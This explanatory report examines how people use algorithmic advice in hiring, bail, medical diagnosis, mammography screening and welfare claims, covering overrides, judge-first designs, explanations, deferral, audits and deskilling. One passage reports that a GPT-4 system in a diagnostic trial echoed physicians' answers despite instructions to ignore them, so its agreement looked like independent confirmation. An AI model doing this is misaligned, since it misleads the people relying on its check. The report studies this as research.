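Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the applicants available. If exceptions mostly reflected something useful that managers had learned in interviews, these hires should have been at least as good as other managers'. Green applicants whom a manager had passed over but hired later also tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. The researchers' output data showed no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers.

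The result is an average, so some of the exceptions were probably right. It doesn't show why managers made the wrong ones. They may have preferred people like themselves, or overestimated how much they could learn from an interview. For these jobs, though, the companies would probably have done better by giving managers less discretion.

### Which overrides carried information?

Access to extra facts doesn't by itself explain which overrides were good. Bail judges see the defendant and hiring managers meet the applicant, yet most of them did worse than the score. A good interview or a remorseful expression feels informative but may be a weak predictor of whether someone will stay in a job or come to court. What a caller says about a child bears much more directly on the danger to that child. Overrides added information when people had a relevant fact that the score lacked and gave it roughly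 the weight it deserved. The best tenth of judges seem to have met this standard, and the Allegheny workers probably did too.

Other overrides were inconsistent, as in New York, where even a model that imitated the judges outperformed them. Prejudice is harder to establish, because researchers can rarely rule out every legitimate difference between two cases. The best sign is a pattern like the one reported in Kentucky, where judges gave the same recommendation less weight if the defendant was Black.

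A court can start to tell these apart by checking its own records for cases where a judge released someone against the score's advice, since it can see how those turned out. Suppose a judge releases 40 people whom the score rated at a 50% risk of missing court. If she picked them at random from people with that rating, about 20 should miss it. If only 12 do, and the 50% was accurate, she probably had useful information that the score left out. The court can't see whether the people she jailed against the score's advice would have missed court, so it would need to compare her cases with those of more lenient judges, and a small court may not have enough of them.

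## Can better presentation of the advice improve human judgement?

An agency can change how its officers use a score without changing the score. It can hide the score until the officer has formed her own view, make her stop and think, explain the score, or show how uncertain it is. It can also tell her how her cases turned out.

All of these changes risk making an officer warier of right advice as well as wrong advice. As with overrides, doubting right advice does more harm the more accurate the machine is. If the machine is right 90% of the time, improving people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its advice is wrong doesn't make up for losing three points when it is right, because right advice is nine times as common. So a trial in which people accept fewer of the machine's errors doesn't show that they make better decisions overall.

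### Judging before or after the machine

An officer who reads the file before she sees the score can't anchor on the score. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this order helps doctors. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

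The AI-first group (27 physicians) pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. The AI-second group (43 physicians) first answered using ordinary references such as PubMed, then gave the system the case and their answers, and could revise those answers after reading its analysis. In both groups, the system could also list where it and the physician disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

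| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

Both orders led to better results than ordinary references, but neither group outperformed the AI alone. The three-point gap between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

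The machine scored well above the unaided physicians, so anything that made them follow it more closely would probably have raised their scores. That weakens the case this result makes for showing the machine's analysis first. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects patients when the machine is wrong. It was sometimes wrong in the trial. After reading its analysis, physicians in the AI-second group improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

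Having the physician judge first also affected the AI's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The model was apparently repeating the physician's answers, although it had been instructed to ignore them. A physician may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it is partly a repetition of her own opinion. A hospital could avoid this by running the model on each case before anyone enters an opinion, and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

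Other evidence suggests that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice does make people more independent. Xu and colleagues studied nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, especially if it came with a written explanation. Whether greater independence improves their decisions depends on how good the AI is.

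### Forced reflection

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step in a decision that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes the person think. Long before they had AI, doctors used such steps as checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and rules that required them to exclude an alternative first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to machine advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The three forcing designs required participants to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds. In the comparison designs, participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.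 The table shows how often they identified the right ingredient.

| | All meals | Meals the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forced reflection | 57% | 27% |

With forced reflection, people followed 48% of wrong suggestions, down from 64%. It also roughly halved the harm from wrong advice, from 41 points to 22, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss almost cancelled the gain. If the effects stayed the same size, forced reflection would lower overall accuracy with any machine right more than about 79% of the time.

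The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an agency that lets its staff choose the design may end up with one that offers little protection against the AI's mistakes. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, forced reflection significantly improved performance on wrong suggestions only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*.

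In a harder test, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students an AI that became less accurate during the test. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy was 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

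Half of the participants saw the AI's advice first. The other half classified the recording themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six people mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

In the last block, those who judged before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The first group scored lower because people were abandoning correct answers. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, so harder recordings or listener fatigue didn't explain the low score.

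One possible reason is that in a yes-or-no task, an AI that is always wrong disagrees with every correct answer and agrees with every wrong one. Given what a physician had read about the AI, it was sensible for her to give way when it disagreed with the answer she had already chosen. If she is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are unrelated, then when they disagree she would put the odds at 0.96 × 0.20 to 0.04 × 0.80, or 6 to 1, in the AI's favour. The participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that many of them blamed themselves for the disagreements.

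The result in the last block is fragile. Each group had only 24 people, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance in a simple test on the published averages (*p* of about 0.09), although the pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. Over the whole experiment, the two groups did about equally well. The study is therefore decent evidence that judging first doesn't protect people from a failing machine, but weak evidence that it makes things worse. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three designs that forced reflection also did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations.

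Judging first does have a benefit that accuracy scores don't measure, because it leaves a record of what people thought before they saw the advice. A physician who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 96% of the time should disagree on about 22 recordings in 100. In the last block, such a physician would have disagreed with the AI on about eight recordings out of ten. If both were working normally, the chance of at least that many disagreements would be roughly one in 5,500. A program that counted disagreements could have flagged the problem when most of the physicians had noticed nothing. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect such faults than physicians treating patients under time pressure.

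### Explanations

An explanation might highlight the words in a document that most influenced the machine's answer, or give a short argument for that answer. Designers hope that people will notice bad reasoning and reject the advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation.

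On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had most influenced its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. They tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its answer either way. On the reviews, phrases that one of the researchers had picked out by hand did not lead to significantly better results than the AI's own highlights. (On the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer did raise accuracy on its errors by about five points, perhaps because most people found those errors obvious.)

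Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, think explanations failed in such experiments because checking one took about as much effort as doing the task. In five studies with 731 people, they used a task that let them vary the effort. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a path from the start to the exit the AI recommended, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

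In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve without help, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the path was highlighted. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than a highlighted path, because people had to trace them through the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned more for a correct answer.

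These results fit the earlier calculation of what a check is worth. With a system that is right 98% of the time, a check prevented an average loss of $6 but took 20 minutes of an officer's time, which cost $10 at $30 an hour. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, the check costs $1 and is worth doing.

Mazes are unusual, though, because the explanation can prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, whoever drew the path. Few explanations of a fraud score work like this. An officer who reads that the score is high because of "irregular income and a recent move" still can't tell whether the claimant is cheating. If the explanation is instead that the claimant declared a rent of $900 but the lease on page 4 gives $700, she can check the lease. Agencies could ask suppliers for explanations that an officer can check against the file, at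 least where the advice depends on specific facts.

People also need knowledge to check an AI's explanation. In the study of skin conditions, AI advice with a written explanation raised the accuracy of members of the public by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence. If the figures for the public are percentage points, the advice would still improve untrained people's accuracy on average as long as the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

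### Confidence figures and traffic lights

A confidence figure can help an officer choose which AI recommendations to check. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 reviews on which it was less confident (28%) and one of the other 25 (4%). At those error rates, if a wrong decision costs $500 and a check catches 60% of errors, each check prevents an average loss of $84 in the less confident half and $12 in the other, so an officer with little time should spend it on the less confident half.

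This works only if the figures are calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's raw figures, which matched its accuracy poorly.

People can know where to look and still not know the answer. Another display in the study highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly.

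Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to trained physicians in an earlier trial, have also tested a warning that comes from other AI models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosis assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was the average of assessments by three models from different families.

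Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would average about 15 points on those cases. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both.

It is also unclear whether these physicians checked the advice or just followed a second machine. A red light doesn't give a diagnosis, so physicians who rejected ChatGPT's suggestion still had to find a better one. The higher scores therefore suggest that they did some thinking of their own. A welfare officer making a yes-or-no decision wouldn't need to think, because she could do the opposite of what the system recommended whenever the light turned red.

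Researchers could test whether physicians check the advice or just obey the light by showing some of them misleading lights, green for planted errors and red for sound advice. Accuracy would fall only slightly among those who checked, but much more among those who obeyed. A hospital might also want to know how well the models would do without a physician, with one of the other three supplying the diagnosis whenever the light was red. If the models alone scored as high as the physicians did, the lights would have improved the outcome without giving the physicians any more control over it.

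The planted errors probably made the lights look better than they would in ordinary use. The researchers had inserted these errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. The other models are more likely to share ChatGPT's own errors, since models often get the same questions wrong. Suppose ChatGPT gets ten cases out of 100 wrong, and the light turns red for nine of its 90 correct answers. If the light turns red for eight of the ten errors, two remain among 83 green cases, or 2.4%. If it turns red for only four because the other models make the same mistakes, six remain among 87 green cases, or 6.9%. The physician may examine green cases less carefully than she would have without a light.

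### Learning from outcomes

An officer who finds out how her claims turned out can learn when to trust the machine. The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study had to notice the AI's decline without being told which answers were right. If they had seen the correct answer after each recording, they would probably have become suspicious very quickly, because an AI that is 96% accurate should get both cases wrong in only about one of every 625 pairs.

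Few experiments give people the chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the right answers as they went along. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

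The table shows how well people and machines did together compared with whichever was better alone, in the same units (Hedges' *g*) as the original analysis.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Results with explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how far to trust them. That is plausible, but only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero, and the 0.30 comes from just 24 results. None of the studies varied only the feedback, so those that gave it may differ in other ways. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, however, participants received feedback after every item, and explanations still did not improve their performance with the AI. Participants working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is easier to achieve when the two are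 about equally accurate.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments come closer to a direct test. Participants who received feedback became more selective, but they were also paid for correct answers.

People learn less from feedback when errors are rare. An officer whose system is right 98% of the time will see about two errors in 100 claims. If its accuracy falls to 95%, she will see about five. These counts vary by chance, so she would need roughly 200 claims to be reasonably sure that accuracy had fallen, and many more to learn which kinds of claim the system gets wrong.

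The officer may also never learn the outcomes of the claims. An agency could deal with this by fully investigating a random sample of claims, whatever their scores, and showing officers the results. The results should include how often each officer's own overrides were right, so that she sees her own errors as well as the machine's. But Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that seeing her own errors may not make her less confident in herself.

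### What holds across the trials

Making people warier in general did little to improve their overall accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, forced reflection led participants to reject more wrong suggestions, but apparently also more right ones. Persuasive explanations increased acceptance of both. The more promising displays gave people information about the specific advice they were judging, such as a path that ran through a wall or a warning from models that didn't make the same error. Even these helped only when the person could find a better answer.

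Wrong advice usually still did harm. In the experiments by Buçinca's and Schlicker's teams, people who judged with forced reflection did worse when the machine was wrong or unreliable than people did without advice. The primary care physicians in the skin study are the main exception.

All of these trials used written cases, recordings, photographs or puzzles, usually in a single session, so they can't show whether an officer would still read the explanations or take the traffic light seriously after a year. An agency could find out by occasionally inserting test claims with known answers, some with right advice, some with wrong advice and some with none. It would need to repeat the test whenever it upgraded the system, because the screen's net effect depends on how often the machine is right. A screen that raises accuracy by 20 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by two points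 when the advice is right is slightly beneficial with a machine that is right 90% of the time, but harmful with one that is right 95% of the time.

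## Should the machine choose which cases a person decides?

Most of the designs so far show a person the machine's advice on every case, including the many on which she is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Under deferral, the machine decides some cases alone and sends her the rest. She can't overturn good decisions on cases she never receives, and she has more time for the others. (Vaccaro and colleagues' second meta-analysis found better results where people and machines divided the work, but that comparison was weak.)

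The usual rule is to estimate, for each case, how likely the machine and the person are each to be right, then give the case to whichever has the better chance.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 claims, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 unusual.

| | 800 ordinary claims | 200 unusual claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95% right | 60% right | 88% |
| Officer alone | 85% right | 80% right | 84% |
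| Deferral | Machine, 95% right | Officer, 80% right | 92% |

With deferral, the officer and the machine together get 760 ordinary claims and 160 unusual ones right, which is better than either does alone. The officer doesn't have to judge when to trust the machine, because the rule already determines that.

### When the machine misjudges which claims are unusual

The 92% assumes that the system sorts the claims perfectly. Each unusual claim that it sends to the officer raises the expected number of right decisions by 0.20, because she is right 80% of the time and the machine 60%. Each ordinary claim that it sends her by mistake lowers the number by 0.10. If it always sends her 200 claims, the results are:

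| Unusual claims sent | Ordinary claims sent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 92% |
| 150 | 50 | 90.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 89% |
| 40 (chosen at random) | 160 | 87.2% |

Sending claims to her improves on the machine alone only if more than a third of those claims are unusual. A system that recognises only half of the unusual claims still meets this condition, but it loses three quarters of the gain.

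The loss can be worse than the table shows, because the machine may fail to recognise the unusual claims on which it is confidently wrong. Suppose it would be right on 80 of the 100 unusual claims it recognises but on only 40 of the 100 it misses. The officer is then no better than the machine on the unusual claims she receives and worse on the ordinary ones, and overall accuracy falls to 87%.

### Estimating who is more likely to be right

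Older systems could decline to answer when they were unsure, and engineers set a fixed penalty for each refusal. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the expected error of the person who would receive the case, and called this *learning to defer*. In their example, a system is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If it defers whenever it is unsure, it will pass these cases to a doctor, but it should decide them itself if the doctor is even worse at detecting them. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased system should send her fewer cases from that group.

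Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that giving each case to the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right, minimises errors. The obvious way to apply this rule is to train one model to answer the question and a second to predict whether the person will answer correctly, then compare the first model's confidence in its answer with the second's confidence in the person. Both models need past cases with known answers, and the second also needs the person's decisions on them.

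Training the two models separately can waste the machine's capacity. For example, a simple fraud model could learn to judge either students or self-employed claimants well, but not both, while the officer it works with is excellent with the self-employed. If the model is trained alone to cover everyone, it might do badly on both groups. They would do better together if the model specialised in students and sent her the self-employed. Mozannar and Sontag's method allows this by treating "send it to the person" as one more answer. During training, the model gets credit for the correct answer on every case, and also for deferring on cases that the person got right.

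These early studies mostly tested the method on simulated people. Madras and colleagues had trouble finding data on real decisions, and an agency would too. If the agency never learns whether the claimants it suspended were honest, it can't estimate how often the machine or the officer is right.

The estimates can also go out of date. If the officer's accuracy on unusual claims falls from 80% to 60% because a steady run of difficult files exhausts her, deferring to her is no better than using the machine alone. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses changes in people's accuracy, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses experts with too many cases, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses choosing among a changing group of experts.

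### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on letting a machine choose which cases get human attention comes from breast-cancer screening. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that in an early test on old scans from a screening programme, the AI alone detected 84.6% of cancers and the average radiologist 87.2%. Detection rose to 89.8% when the AI cleared scans it classified as normal with high confidence and assisted radiologists with the rest. This combination also cleared more healthy women correctly. Health Imaging notes that the data were retrospective, so the test can't show how radiologists behave once a machine is choosing their cases.

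The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The system also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan before turning the marks on.

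The detection and workload figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three rows come from the final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

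| | Two radiologists | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False alarms | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Scan readings | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20%, and they didn't. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

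AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be harmless cancers that doctors will now treat. The AI group had no more of the least aggressive early cancers than the other group, which is somewhat reassuring.

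MASAI can't show how much of the benefit came from the allocation, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the scores and marks. The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists more alert with high-risk scans and less inclined to raise false alarms with low-risk ones. But the radiologists didn't always follow the scores. They were told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of this group.

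A low score could still lead to a missed cancer, since only one radiologist reads the scan and she has been told to expect nothing. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier retrospective studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers detected by screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but still to only about 45% of interval cancers. The score is much better at picking out cancers that radiologists already find than those they miss. But some interval cancers aren't visible on the earlier scan, so no allocation of readers would have caught them.

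The results also come from one country, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, as a Barcelona radiologist points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

### Scans that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, at least one person read every scan. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 31,301 women in Spain in which an AI system cleared low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman also had standard screening by two radiologists, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same scans without leaving anyone's screening to the AI alone.

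The AI-supported method cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it also recalled 14.8% more women, too large an increase to meet the trial's standard. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, which means about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. Since the machine recalled nobody by itself, the increase must have come from how radiologists read the scans it didn't clear, perhaps because they knew these were the riskier ones.

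Hospitals haven't generally taken this step. DenseBreast-info reports that a radiologist always makes the final reading of a mammogram, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

### Shortlists instead of answers

A machine can also share a decision with a person by narrowing the options. It might reduce 16 possible diagnoses to three and let the doctor choose one. Researchers call such a shortlist a *prediction set*.

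The usual way to make such a list is *conformal prediction*. Designers take a sample of cases with known answers and record the probability that the machine assigned to the right answer in each. If that probability was at least 10% in 95 cases out of 100, the system lists every answer to which it assigns at least 10% in a new case. The list will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, provided that new cases resemble the old ones.

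If the person must choose from the list,

accuracy = (chance that the list contains the right answer) × (chance that she picks it when it does).

If the machine's list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and a person picks it in 90% of those cases, the person is right 85.5% of the time overall. A shorter list makes the choice easier but leaves out the right answer more often. The best length depends on how people choose, so finding it requires experiments.

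In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the machine 84.8%. Some people had to choose from a list of categories picked by the machine, while others could also select "Other" and give a different answer. Those restricted to the list did better at every useful list length.

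The explanation is again that overrides hurt more often than they helped. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) reports that people with the "Other" option sometimes found the right answer when the list had left it out, but more often the right answer was on the list and they still got it wrong.

A later experiment, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), had 1,600 people make a series of decisions in a game about containing wildfires. The AI alone played far better than unaided people. People who could choose only among moves the AI had shortlisted did about 30% better than unaided people and over 2% better than the AI alone. The gain over the AI is small but notable, because adding a person to a much stronger machine usually makes the results worse.

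These participants had no relevant information that the machine lacked. A doctor who does have such information might have good reason to choose an answer outside the list, and a strict system would force her to give one she knows is wrong. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) looks for ways to limit cases where someone errs with the system but would have been right without it. Even a list that contains the right answer can be hard to use well, because it doesn't show how likely each answer is. With a 10% cut-off, the estimated odds between two listed answers might be 50-50 or nine to one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a person to use such a list.

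Shortlists also do little for a welfare officer whose only options are to pay or suspend. The machine either lists both, which leaves the whole decision to her, or lists one, which leaves her nothing to decide, so the shortlist works the same way as deferral.

### The Estonian robot judge

In a tiered court, a machine rules first and a judge hears appeals, so the losing party chooses which cases a person decides. The standard example has been Estonia's reported system for small claims. In 2019, the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* repeated a Wired report that the Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer to design a "robot judge".

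In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry calls the Wired article misleading and says the Estonian public sector never had such a project, or even the ambition. Estonia therefore provides no evidence about whether tiered courts work.

The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure that creditors use to claim debts. Software already generates and sends the documents. This plan is much more modest than a robot judge, but it would affect many people. According to NJORD Law Firm, Estonian county courts received 45,566 applications for payment orders in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil matters. A debtor who doesn't understand the order, or never reads it, could lose money without a judge looking at the claim.

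### The 800 claims nobody opens

In the worked example, deferral produces 80 errors. The officer makes 40 on the unusual claims, and the machine makes 40 on the 800 ordinary claims, which she never sees. She would have made 120 errors on those 800 claims, so the claimants as a group are better off with deferral. But for four fifths of them there is no human in the loop, however the arrangement is classified in law.

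Deferral also works worst where a person would be most useful. When a claim depends on a fact that was never recorded, the case looks ordinary in the data, so the machine keeps it. The system can learn that officers do better on certain types of claim, but it can't identify which claimant would have explained everything over the phone.

*Human-set thresholds* let the agency decide which kinds of error no person will review. It might have the machine pay claims with a fraud score below 20, suspend those above 90, and send the rest to an officer. It could also remove the upper threshold, so that the machine can pay claims but not suspend them. The unreviewed errors would then all be payments to fraudsters, and no honest tenant would lose support without an officer's decision. The officer would have more work and would wrongly pay some claims that the machine would have suspended, but this may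 be worthwhile if cutting off an honest tenant is the worse mistake. In the Spanish trial, the machine could likewise clear a scan but not recall a woman, but there the unreviewed error is a missed cancer, which is the worse mistake.

A *right of appeal* can correct individual errors, but only if the person affected notices them. If 20 of the machine's 40 errors go against claimants and a quarter of those claimants appeal, a human reviewer sees five of the 40 errors. People who receive a payment through fraud don't appeal it, and a woman whose scan the machine wrongly cleared doesn't know there is anything to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system is accurate.

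*Random audits* don't depend on anyone complaining. An audit of 5% of the ordinary claims would include only about two of the 40 errors, but it can show how often the machine is wrong. It also provides new evidence of how well officers do on ordinary claims, which the agency otherwise stops collecting once deferral begins.

An audit has to be more thorough than an ordinary decision, though. Suppose the officer rechecks 200 ordinary claims with her usual 85% accuracy, and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. She will disagree with the machine on about 37, but the machine will be wrong on only eight or nine of those. An agency that counted every disagreement as a machine error would put the machine's error rate at 18.5% when it is 5%.

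Audits work less well when errors are rare. If one in 2,000 cleared scans contained a visible cancer, radiologists would have to reread about 2,000 scans to find one. Screening programmes can instead use cancer registries to find out what happened to every woman, as the MASAI trial did, but this is slow. The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026. The researchers also planned a quicker check. After enrolling 80,000 women, they tested whether AI-supported screening found more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, but standard screening found 5.1, so AI-supported screening could have missed two fifths of the cancers that radiologists normally find and still have passed the check.

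## Can human control last as people lose practice and machines get faster?

Audits, appeals and overrides depend on people who can judge a case without the machine. An agency that has just automated its claims has plenty of these people, because its officers spent years deciding claims by hand. Ten years later many of those officers will have left, and their successors may never have decided an ordinary claim.

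Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers who think people are unreliable automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator mostly watches the system and takes over when it fails. Handling an unusual failure takes more skill than routine work, but the machine has taken away the routine work that kept her skilled.

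An operator who lacks practice loses the fine timing in her hands and finds it harder to recall knowledge she rarely uses. She also lacks a feel for the current situation. In plants that people ran by hand, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but they don't get that time in an emergency. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

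A welfare officer under deferral is in much the same position. The machine handles the 800 ordinary claims and sends her the 200 unusual ones, but she would have learned what a normal payslip looks like from the ordinary ones.

Watching the machine doesn't keep an operator skilled either. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An agency that makes officers type a reason for every approval may have the same trouble. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

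### The Polish endoscopists

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps in late 2021. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The system was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

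Before, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

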